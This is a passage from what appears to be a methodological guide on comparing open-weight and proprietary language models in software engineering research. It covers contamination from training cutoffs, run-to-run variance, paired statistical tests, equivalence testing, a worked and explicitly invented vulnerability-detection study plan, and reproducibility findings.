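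Using the release date as the training cutoff is cautious, because training data normally ends some months earlier. When a developer gives no cutoff date, Wu and colleagues assume that it was three months before release. On that assumption, the February tasks were new to GPT-5.4 too. It also scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2, so there is no sign that it benefited from seeing them in training.

The safest choice is to use only tasks newer than both models. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were on the leaderboard by December, so the February tasks were new to both. GPT-5.2 led on those tasks by 3.5 points, or two tasks. Scoring each model on all the tasks that are new to it would keep more data, but the two models' task sets could differ in difficulty.

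Tasks dated between the two models' training cutoffs are still useful for checking contamination. Suppose an open-weight model's training data ends in June and a proprietary model's in December. If the proprietary model leads by 8 points on tasks from July to December but by 3 on tasks from January onwards, having seen the earlier tasks in training may account for about 5 points of its lead on them. A change in difficulty that affected both models equally would not produce this pattern, but chance easily could if each period has only a few dozen tasks.

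## Repeated runs and statistical comparison

GPT-5.2's two-task lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 on SWE-rebench could easily be due to chance. A model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, and it might have scored differently on another set of tasks. Repeating the test on the same tasks reduces only the uncertainty from variation between runs.

### Why output varies at temperature zero

Identical requests at temperature zero should get identical replies, but they often don't because the model's token scores vary slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008. Adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1, because rounding removes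 each small number in turn.

Rounding doesn't fully explain the variation, because a processor usually adds numbers in the same order when it repeats exactly the same job. Horace He's September 2025 article on Thinking Machines' *Connectionism* blog attributes most of the variation to batching. The number of requests in a batch depends on how busy the host is, and a different batch size can change the order of the additions. Willison (2025) reports that Thinking Machines also released code that made Qwen3-8B give repeatable output in vLLM. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls such software batch-invariant, meaning that other requests in the batch do not affect a reply. Researchers can install it for a model they run themselves, but not for a proprietary model behind an API.

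A tiny change in token scores can alter which token a model picks when two are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model chose "know" over "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one reply, but "have" over "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, and the replies diverged from there. Yuan and colleagues ran four small open-weight models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. On easy LiveCodeBench problems, the standard deviation of each model's score was between 0.8 and 2.3 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, it was below 0.4 points.

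Hosts can also change their software or send requests to different machines. Five runs on one afternoon may all use the same faulty setup, so their close agreement doesn't show that the score would be the same a month later.

Agents have more opportunities to diverge because each action affects what the model reads next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds, with ten runs per setup and 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then wrote "search for the Paginator class" in one run and "check the Django source code" in the other. The first run put its patch in the wrong place, and the second solved the task.

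Temperature zero did not reduce the variation between runs, and it lowered the share of issues DeepSWE-preview resolved in the same scaffold from 31.4% at temperature 1.0 to 20.4%. Using the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference about 36. These run counts apply to differences on the same 500 issues and don't account for the possibility that other issues would give a different result.

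### The variance study of 16 models

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of uncertainty. They collected the 100 newest free LeetCode problems on 22 March 2026 and gave them to 16 models, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. LeetCode's judge tested each program. Five requests to GPT-4.1 for one problem returned nothing, so they dropped that problem for every model, leaving 99 problems and 15,840 judged runs.

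Suppose a model solves problem i with probability p_i. The between-task variance, σ_b², measures how much p_i differs from one problem to another. The within-task variance, μ_w, is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which is largest when a model solves a problem half the time and zero when it always or never does. With N problems and R runs of each, the variance of the score is

Var(score) = (σ_b² + μ_w / R) / N

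More runs shrink only the second term, while more problems shrink both. For GPT-4.1 with the longer prompt, σ_b² was 0.188 and μ_w was 0.055. The formula then gives these standard errors:

| Design | Requests | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 99 problems, one run | 99 | 5.0 points |
| 99 problems, five runs | 495 | 4.5 points |
| 99 problems, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 4.4 points |
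| 198 problems, one run | 198 | 3.5 points |

Doubling the number of problems would improve the precision of GPT-4.1's estimate far more than any number of repeated runs. For the median model, unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by at most 14%, and this limit ranged from 2% for Qwen-Turbo to 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. The limits are low because repeated runs usually agreed. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

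Zhou and colleagues also calculate the interval that results from treating all 495 runs of a model as independent. For GPT-4.1, this interval is 8.6 points wide. That is too narrow for performance on new problems of the same kind, where the correct width is 18.2 points, and too wide for performance on these 99 problems, where the correct width is 4.1 points.

With intervals that account for the choice of problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate at the 95% level. The order of Gemini 3.1 Pro (86.7%), o4-mini (86.1%) and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 (84.0%) is uncertain. An open-weight model led in one of the three clearly separated pairs, with DeepSeek-V3.2 scoring 48.7% against 41.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

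Not every model ran with the configured temperature of 0.3, top-p of 0.9 and limit of 4,096 tokens. The Claude models ran without a set top-p, and o4-mini ran without a set temperature or top-p because it accepts neither. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a limit of 16,384 tokens, and o4-mini had that limit on half the problems and 4,096 on the other half. Claude had to return its code through a tool call, which made the code easier to extract. The logs recorded the configured values rather than the ones sent, so the researchers had to work out the actual settings from their old client code.

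These differences barely affect the variance estimates, which compare each model with itself, and Zhou and colleagues left o4-mini and one version of Gemini out of the median. The differences matter more for the ranking, because a 4,096-token limit could cut off responses from models that reason by default.

The best number of runs also depends on what a new problem costs. If writing and checking a problem costs c_p and one answer costs c_g, the most precise design for a given budget uses

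R* = √(μ_w × c_p / (σ_b² × c_g))

runs per problem. With Zhou and colleagues' typical variances, five runs would be the best choice if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as one answer. Even when extra runs add little precision, two or three are enough for a rough estimate of the two variances, which a single run cannot provide.

The 14% limit applies to short problems at a low temperature and should not be used for coding agents. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. That implies a within-task variance of about 0.11, roughly as large as the between-task variance. Unlimited runs would make its interval nearly 30% narrower than a single run would, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only ten runs.

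### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, the difference between their scores is usually more precise than either score, because tasks that are hard for one model are often hard for the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends analysing the difference on each question.

Suppose models A and B each attempt 500 tasks once. A solves 320 (64%) and B solves 305 (61%).

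| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 260 | 60 | 320 |
| A fails | 45 | 135 | 180 |
| Total | 305 | 195 | 500 |

The difference is (60 − 45)/500, or 3 points. If b is the share of tasks that only A solves and c the share that only B solves, the paired standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / N) = √((0.12 + 0.09 − 0.03²) / 500) ≈ 2.0 points

Ignoring the pairing and adding the variances of the two scores gives a standard error of √((0.64 × 0.36 + 0.61 × 0.39) / 500), or about 3.1 points. The 95% interval runs from −1 to 7 points with pairing and from −3 to 9 without it. Pairing makes the estimate more precise without requiring more data, but A's lead could still be due to chance.

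McNemar's test uses only the 105 tasks on which the models disagree, because the other 395 do not show which model is better. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) compares the exact form of the test to coin tosses. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. A fair coin tossed 105 times produces a split at least as uneven as 60 to 45 about 17% of the time, so the p-value is 0.17. A would have needed to win about 64 of the 105 disagreements for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

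Another method is bootstrapping, which resamples the tasks. The researcher draws 500 tasks at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keeps both models' results for each task together. The researcher repeats this several thousand times, recalculating the difference between the models each time, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval. Bootstrapping also works with several runs per task, as long as all the runs of a drawn task stay together, whereas McNemar's test in its basic form needs a single pass or fail for each model on each task.

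Tasks from the same project may not be independent. SWE-bench has many issues from Django, and a model that knows Django well may do better on all of them. Sampling whole projects rather than single tasks accounts for this. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports that among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test with more than 12,000 questions, four of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close to separate reliably. Accounting for the grouping of questions into 14 subjects raised the number to six.

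Kotawala also gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% level:

N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c − (b − c)²) / δ²

For a true difference of 3 points and the disagreement rates above, N* is about 1,820. The 500-task benchmark is therefore much too small to detect that difference reliably with one run of each model.

Repeated runs can help a paired comparison more than Zhou and colleagues' 14% suggests, because pairing has already removed much of the variation in task difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that two typical models scoring near 50% on HumanEval must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, and by 8 with it. Averaging many runs as well lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. The benefit of repeated runs depends on temperature. On CRUXEval,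 a test of code understanding, run-to-run noise was the larger part of the uncertainty at temperature 0.8 but not at 0.2. Zhou and colleagues used pairing and five runs at temperature 0.3, but most neighbouring models were still too close to separate.

### What SafeLLM4SE's interval covers

*SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) proposes a method for repeated testing and tries it on the proprietary gemini-3.1-flash-lite and the open-weight qwen2.5-coder:7b. Ortin ran each model on all 164 HumanEval tasks at least 30 times, continuing until the 95% interval for its average score was no more than one point wide. Gemini needed 30 runs and Qwen-Coder needed 67.

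| | Gemini | Qwen-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 93.35% | 82.38% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 1.10 points | 2.04 points |
| 95% interval for the average | 92.94% to 93.76% | 81.88% to 82.87% |

Gemini scored 10.97 points higher than Qwen-Coder, with a 95% interval of 10.33 to 11.60, and its worst run beat Qwen-Coder's best. This is very strong evidence that Gemini does better on these 164 tasks in this setup. A single run of each model would almost certainly have given the same order, because the gap is nearly five times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs.

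Ortin computed the interval by resampling complete runs, so every sample contained the same 164 tasks. According to the paper, the intervals for the two averages describe repeated runs of a fixed test. With 100 times as many runs, the interval for the difference would shrink from 1.3 points wide to about 0.13, but the extra runs would provide no more evidence about the models' performance on any other task.

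The published figures allow a rough estimate of the interval for a different set of similar tasks. Subtracting the run-to-run variance from the total leaves a between-task variance of about 0.04 for Gemini and 0.08 for Qwen-Coder. If the correlation between the two models' success rates across tasks is 0.5, which is only a guess, the interval for the difference widens sixfold, to about 7 to 15 points, and Gemini still leads throughout. Calculating the actual correlation would require the results for each task.

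Even the wider interval applies only to other tasks like HumanEval's. It depends on the 164 hand-written tasks being a random sample of some larger group, which they are not. Resampling cannot show how the models would do on C code, bug reports or a large repository, because the data contain none of these. Only testing the models on those jobs directly would show that. The 15,908 solutions from Ortin's 97 runs would have been enough to give both models one attempt at almost 8,000 different tasks.

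The comparison also supports only limited conclusions about open and proprietary models in general. Qwen-Coder has only 7 billion parameters, and Ortin chose a temperature of 2.0 to exaggerate the variation between runs. Ortin reports no sampling setting other than temperature, so the services may have used different values for the others.

### Comparing many models

A researcher who tests many pairs of models will find some significant differences by chance. Sixteen models form 120 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about six pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. The same problem arises when researchers test several prompts, benchmarks or scores and report only the significant results.

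Three common corrections use stricter limits for the p-values. Bonferroni divides 5% by the number of tests, m. Holm sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 5%/m, 5%/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first one above its limit. Both keep the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among all the significant ones. It finds the largest p-value that is at or below its limit and counts that one and every smaller one as significant. These are the limits for four invented p-values:

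| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| 0.300 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

One difference is significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and three under Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm is a better default than Bonferroni because it gives the same protection against false positives and never finds fewer differences. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a broad search whose findings another experiment will check. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, applies Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg to every pair of models, so the user cannot correct only for the pairs that end up in the paper.

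Zhou and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons across their 15 neighbouring pairs. They point out that a correction could only increase the number of unresolved pairs, which would strengthen their main point. However, it could also remove some of the three differences they found.

### Testing whether two models are equivalent

A small test can find no significant difference between an open-weight and a proprietary model even when the gap is large. Suppose the models attempt the same 50 tasks, and the proprietary model alone solves eight while the open-weight model alone solves three. The proprietary model leads by 10 percentage points, but the p-value is 0.23. This result doesn't establish that the models differ, but it also doesn't justify concluding that the open-weight model is just as good, as papers sometimes do.

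To support a claim of equality, the researcher first has to decide how large a difference would matter in practice. This margin defines a region of practical equivalence, such as −5 to 5 points. The usual method, two one-sided tests, checks separately whether the data rule out a lead of 5 points or more for either model. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference is entirely within the region. A Bayesian test, which Peña and Herbold used in SELU, can instead estimate the probability that the difference is inside the region.

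In the example with 500 tasks, the 90% interval for A's lead runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points. It extends beyond 5, so the data don't show that the models are equivalent within 5 points, but the difference isn't significant either. The models would pass the equivalence test with a margin of 7 points, so choosing the margin after seeing the result would make the test meaningless. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set its margin at 5 points and also reported results for 3 and 7, so readers can apply a stricter or looser standard.

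A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on English and Korean versions of puzzles with a margin of 10 points. McNemar's test detected a difference between the languages for four models, but the difference was never more than 4.8 points. A 10-point margin would be generous for choosing a coding model, since it could mean 50 more failures on a test of 500 tasks.

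Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of tasks an equivalence test needs. If the models disagree on a share d of the tasks and the margin is m, an 80% chance of confirming equivalence takes

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

tasks, assuming that the models really are equally good. With the 21% disagreement in the example, a margin of 5 points requires about 520 tasks and a margin of 2 points about 3,250. Any true difference raises these numbers. For two such models, SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks are therefore slightly too few for a margin of 5 points and far too few for 2.

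Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none was based on a numerical margin set in advance. Two unrelated models are likely to disagree on more tasks than a compressed model and its original, so comparing them requires larger tests.

Two models with equal scores can give different answers. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model and its original had identical scores, and in 128 of them the two got different items right. A researcher who wants to replace GPT with an open-weight model for labelling bug reports should check how often the two models' labels agree, even if an equivalence test shows that their accuracy is nearly the same.

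## Planning, running and reporting a comparison

Suppose a company that writes Java software has 5,000 functions labelled as vulnerable or safe. It can use them to fine-tune the open-weight Qwen3-8B on its own server, or prompt GPT-6 Luna or Gemini 3.7 Flash. The study planned below would help it choose. The study's settings and results are invented, except where the text names a source.

### The question and the matching rule

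The company wants to know which option labels functions most accurately when a team is willing to put some work into setting it up, so it is natural to match the options on tuning effort. The researcher gives each option 12 trials on the same development functions and keeps those functions out of the final test. For the fine-tuned model, a trial is one combination of learning rate and number of passes through the data. For the prompted models, it is one prompt wording with a given number of similar examples retrieved from the 5,000.

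The study also tests Qwen3-8B with prompting alone, to show how much fine-tuning helps. It doesn't include a fine-tuned GPT model because OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers, so the results can't show which model learns the task best.

The main score is accuracy on pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its patched version. F1 is a poor choice because a model that labels every function vulnerable gets an F1 of 0.67 on such a test but an accuracy of only 50%. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, tested eight open models and 15 fine-tuned versions on 834 samples of Linux kernel code. Some models labelled almost everything vulnerable and others almost everything safe. The best accuracy was 52.1%, and fine-tuning mostly changed how readily a model labelled code vulnerable. Java functions may be easier than kernel code, but the study should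 still report accuracy on vulnerable and patched functions separately.

### Splitting the data

Szolnoki and Antal (2026), in *JavaVulBench*, provide about 30,600 labelled Java functions from more than 700 projects. They fine-tuned four small open models and measured F1 under several splits:

| Model | Random split | By project | By date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.422 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.343 | 0.256 | 0.097 |
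| UniXcoder | 0.446 | 0.298 | 0.171 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.341 | 0.062 | 0.335 |

Every model did best on the random split, which is the least like the company's situation. CodeBERT scored zeros because it labeled every function safe at the default threshold. On the project split, though, it ranked functions by risk about as well as UniXcoder did, so a threshold chosen on development data might have raised its scores.

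The company will use its tool on new code, so the test functions should be newer than all three models' training data. If the latest training cutoff is April 2026, the researcher collects vulnerabilities fixed between May and October. The fix date is safer to use than the date of the public security notice, which may come months later. JavaVulBench has 5,281 vulnerable functions from 11 years, and at that rate six months should yield about 240. Adding their patched versions makes about 480 test functions.

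If two models disagree on 35% of these functions, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7.5 points. That chance is lower if functions from the same project tend to give similar results. A company that needs to detect a 3-point difference would have to wait for more vulnerabilities.

The researcher has to remove every project in the test set from the training set, along with near-copies of test functions. *SAGE* (2026), another study of vulnerability detection, removed training functions above a similarity threshold of 0.75. Szolnoki and Antal used a threshold of 0.8, and the resulting split was equivalent to the random one, so the researcher should report how many functions the filter removes.

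New test functions are the best protection against contamination, but a quick test for memorization is also worthwhile. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and a DeepSeek model only the name of each test case and asked whether it was vulnerable. The models were right 50% to 52% of the time, so they had not memorized which name had which label. A search of the transcripts for phrases such as "I've seen this before" found none, but this is weaker evidence because a model can use a remembered answer without mentioning it.

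### The pilot

The researcher first runs all the options on 100 development functions to check for truncated replies and invalid labels. In this example, a limit of 4,096 tokens cuts off 9% of Gemini's replies, so the researcher raises the limit to 16,384 for every model. Qwen3-8B, when prompted, sometimes explains the code without giving a label. The researcher makes the format instruction clearer for all the models and decides to count any remaining invalid outputs as errors.

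Dropping a model that fails the pilot would bias the study. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026), a replication with open-weight models, left out several that didn't follow the answer format and acknowledges that this favoured models that are good at following instructions.

Fine-tuning can also change the form of a model's answer. *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* (2025) trains Llama 3.1 8B both to write a label and as a classifier, and compares the two. In this report, Qwen3-8B writes its label, so the same script can score every model.

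De Martino and colleagues describe a pilot for studies without existing labels. People and the model label the same items, and the researcher revises the prompt until the model's labels agree well enough with the human labels.

### The main run and its settings

After the 12 trials, the researcher fixes each option's best settings and runs all 480 functions three times, mixing the requests to the different models over the same three days. Every model has to label the same functions. Szolnoki and Antal ran proprietary models on only 200 functions per split to save money, and they warn readers to compare these models with the fine-tuned ones only on those 200. Yet they also write that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 beat every fine-tuned encoder, a claim based on comparing scores on 200 functions with scores on 4,167.

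The settings table has three columns for values. "Requested" is the value in the plan, "sent" is the value in the logged request or launch command, and "confirmed" is the value shown in the reply, the server log or the bill. The snapshot names are invented too.

| Setting | Model | Requested | Sent | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | GPT-6 Luna | Dated snapshot | gpt-6-luna-2026-10-01 | Same name in all 1,440 replies |
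| Snapshot | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Dated snapshot | gemini-3.7-flash | Same name in all replies, but no date |
| Snapshot | Qwen3-8B | Base weights and adapter from trial 7 | Paths to both files | Both checksums match |
| Host | GPT and Gemini | Owner's API | Owner's address, no gateway | All requests appear in the owner's usage log |
| Host | Qwen3-8B | Own server with vLLM | Local address | Software version and graphics card in the server log |
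| Precision | GPT and Gemini | No choice | Nothing | Unknown |
| Precision | Qwen3-8B | 16-bit | 16-bit launch option | 16-bit in the server log |
| Date | All | 16–18 November 2026 | First request 16 November, 09:02 | Last reply 18 November, 17:40 |
| Temperature | GPT-6 Luna | Owner's default | Setting left out | Value unknown |
| Temperature | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.0 | 1.0 | No effect on this model |
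| Temperature | Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 in the server log |
| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Luna | Medium | Medium | 640 reasoning tokens per reply on average |
| Reasoning effort | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Medium | Medium | 910 reasoning tokens per reply on average |
| Reasoning effort | Qwen3-8B | Off | Off | No reasoning in the replies |
| Token limit | All | 16,384, including reasoning | 16,384 | Longest reply 11,902, none cut off |
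| Prompt | GPT and Gemini | Wording 3 with eight examples | Logged text matches the saved file | Input counts show no truncation |
| Prompt | Qwen3-8B | Wording 3 without examples | Logged text matches the saved file | Input counts show no truncation |
| Retries | All | Up to three per failed request | 14 for GPT, 22 for Gemini, none for Qwen | No requests lost |
| Cost | GPT-6 Luna | At most $100 | $31 estimated from logged tokens | $31 billed |
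| Cost | Gemini 3.7 Flash | At most $100 | $26 estimated from logged tokens | $28 billed |
| Cost | Qwen3-8B | At most $100 | 11 hours on one rented card | $28 billed, including training |

The table covers the main run of the three options. A full report would add the prompted Qwen3-8B and the cost of the tuning trials, and it should keep unknown values marked as unknown. If the paper gave only the first column, readers would reasonably believe that the researcher had chosen Gemini's temperature.

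### The second rule, the analysis and the conclusion

The sensitivity run uses the recommended-settings rule. Each prompted model gets the first draft of the prompt without examples, and the researcher fine-tunes Qwen3-8B with the training library's default settings. This shows what a team could expect if it didn't tune the prompt or the training settings.

The researcher names two main comparisons in advance, fine-tuned Qwen against GPT and against Gemini. Both use the paired bootstrap, which here resamples whole projects, and Holm's correction for two tests. These are the invented accuracies:

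| Option | Equal tuning effort | Recommended settings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 66% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 54% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna, prompted | 57% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, prompted | 62% | 63% |

With equal tuning, fine-tuned Qwen leads GPT by 9 points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 16, and Gemini by 4 points, with an interval from −3 to 11. Under the second rule it still leads GPT, by 8 points, but trails Gemini by 2. The paper could then conclude:

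"After fine-tuning on 5,000 labelled functions, Qwen3-8B classified new Java vulnerabilities and their patches more accurately than GPT-6 Luna did when prompted with examples from the same set. We could not establish whether Qwen3-8B was more accurate than Gemini 3.7 Flash, and which of the two scored higher depended on the matching rule."

The results would not show that Qwen3-8B is a better model than GPT-6 Luna, because Qwen3-8B scored 3 points lower when both were prompted. They are also weak evidence of how the models would perform in everyday use, where safe functions far outnumber vulnerable ones.

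### What the community guidelines require

Sallou, Durieux and Panichella (2023), in *Breaking the Silence*, were early to warn software engineering researchers about closed models, leaked test data and poor reproducibility. Baltes and 21 colleagues have since written much more detailed guidelines, which they last revised on 5 May 2026. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of coding agents, lists the guidelines as accepted by the journal *Empirical Software Engineering*.

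The guidelines separate requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"). A study that skips a recommendation should briefly explain why.

| Topic | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Give the exact model version and the date of the experiment | Give checksums or fingerprints, and reasons for choosing the model |
| Configuration | Give every configured setting that affects the output | Give default values, context window, and quantization level and method |
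| Fine-tuning | Describe the goal, data and procedure | Compare the model before and after, and share the data and weights |
| Prompts | Publish all prompts, and say which model received which | Explain how the prompts developed, and give their exact formatting |
| Statistics | Use suitable tests when comparing models | Repeat the runs and justify how many |
| Open model | Include one in a benchmarking study | Include one in most other studies, and report how often the models agree |

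Researchers should publish their prompts, except for confidential material, and full logs of prompts and replies where privacy allows. If a commercial service hides some details, they should report what they can see and acknowledge the hidden details as a limitation.

The guidelines' configuration requirement covers only configured values, so a paper could comply by reporting a temperature of 0.2 that the host ignored. The "sent" and "confirmed" columns go further than the guidelines and take little extra work if the researcher saves every request and reply.

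According to the guidelines, reviewers should normally treat a missing version or setting as a reason for minor revisions rather than rejection. This is sensible when the researcher still has the logs, but if nobody recorded the snapshot, it can't be recovered in a revision.

### Why include an open-weight model?

The main reason to include an open model is that other researchers can still rerun it after the study's proprietary models have changed or disappeared. Baltes and colleagues require benchmarks to include one because otherwise nobody else may be able to reproduce any of the scores. An open model also lets readers see whether a finding depends on one company's product.

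Hardware cost is the most practical objection to including an open model. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* reports that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 ran out of memory on a machine with eight 80-gigabyte graphics cards. But the guidelines don't require the largest open model, and Qwen3-8B fits on one card because its weights need about 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Researchers can also rent access to a larger open model, although they then have to check the host.

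The other common objection to including an open model is that open models are weaker, but this is a good reason to test proprietary models as well, not to leave open ones out. Baltes and colleagues accept that open models often trail the best proprietary models, which makes it harder to show that a new method improves on the state of the art. They add that reviewers should not penalize a study for this gap.

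Rerunning an open baseline such as Qwen3-8B would check only that model's scores, and GPT's would remain as hard to verify as before. The baseline is more useful when a study's main finding is an effect that should appear in several models, such as a gain from adding examples to the prompt. If the gain appears in both the open and the proprietary model, researchers can still test for it in the open model after the proprietary one is withdrawn.

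*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a pre-registered study of 465 code changes written by AI agents, shows that researchers can follow this advice. The study ran an open-weight model locally alongside two commercial ones, and it reports only partly meeting two of the guidelines' recommendations.

### Can others reproduce the results?

In October 2025, Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce published results from studies that used OpenAI models. Of 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024, 69 used these models. Only 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, and only five of those were complete enough to run. They ran each of the five up to 30 times, or until they had spent about $500. They counted a published result as reproducible if it fell within the 95% interval of the new runs.

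| Task | Published results that the team reproduced |
|---|---|
| Parsing logs | 25 of 32, and the rest were close |
| Detecting vulnerabilities | About two-thirds |
| Writing regular expressions | 5 of 26 |
| Summarizing code | None of those it could rerun |
| Translating code | None of those it reran |

None of the five studies was fully reproducible. The largest gap was in code translation, where the original paper reported 79.9% success for programs translated from Python and the new runs gave 46% to 55%. These failures don't prove that the original results were wrong, because the team had to guess the model snapshot or use a newer one for every study except the log-parsing one, which had fixed its snapshot.

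The vulnerability study is a useful warning for the company's plan because precision in one setup ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs, while accuracy stayed between 50% and 54%. If half the test functions were vulnerable, the median scores imply that the model flagged only about 6% of all the functions, so flagging a few different ones could change precision a lot. The original researchers had run their experiment only twice.

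Most of the obstacles were unrelated to language models. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 provided material that was too incomplete to use. Among the 18 promising papers, the most common problems were missing files and unstated software versions, which affected six papers each. Retired models affected five papers and were the only problem specific to commercial models. Eight of the 85 papers also didn't name the model they used, and only 29 reported its temperature.

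Angermeir and colleagues' sample covers one year, two conferences and one model provider, and they chose not to ask the original authors for help. However, the problem seems to extend beyond their sample. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of 640 papers, also found persistent faults in code and version records. Both studies found that the badges conferences award for good research materials did not guarantee working code. In Angermeir and colleagues' sample, half the papers with a "reusable" badge no longer met its requirements a year later.

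Before publishing, the company's researcher could ask a colleague who had no part in the study to run everything on a clean machine, using only the written instructions. That would expose missing files and unstated versions in time to fix them.
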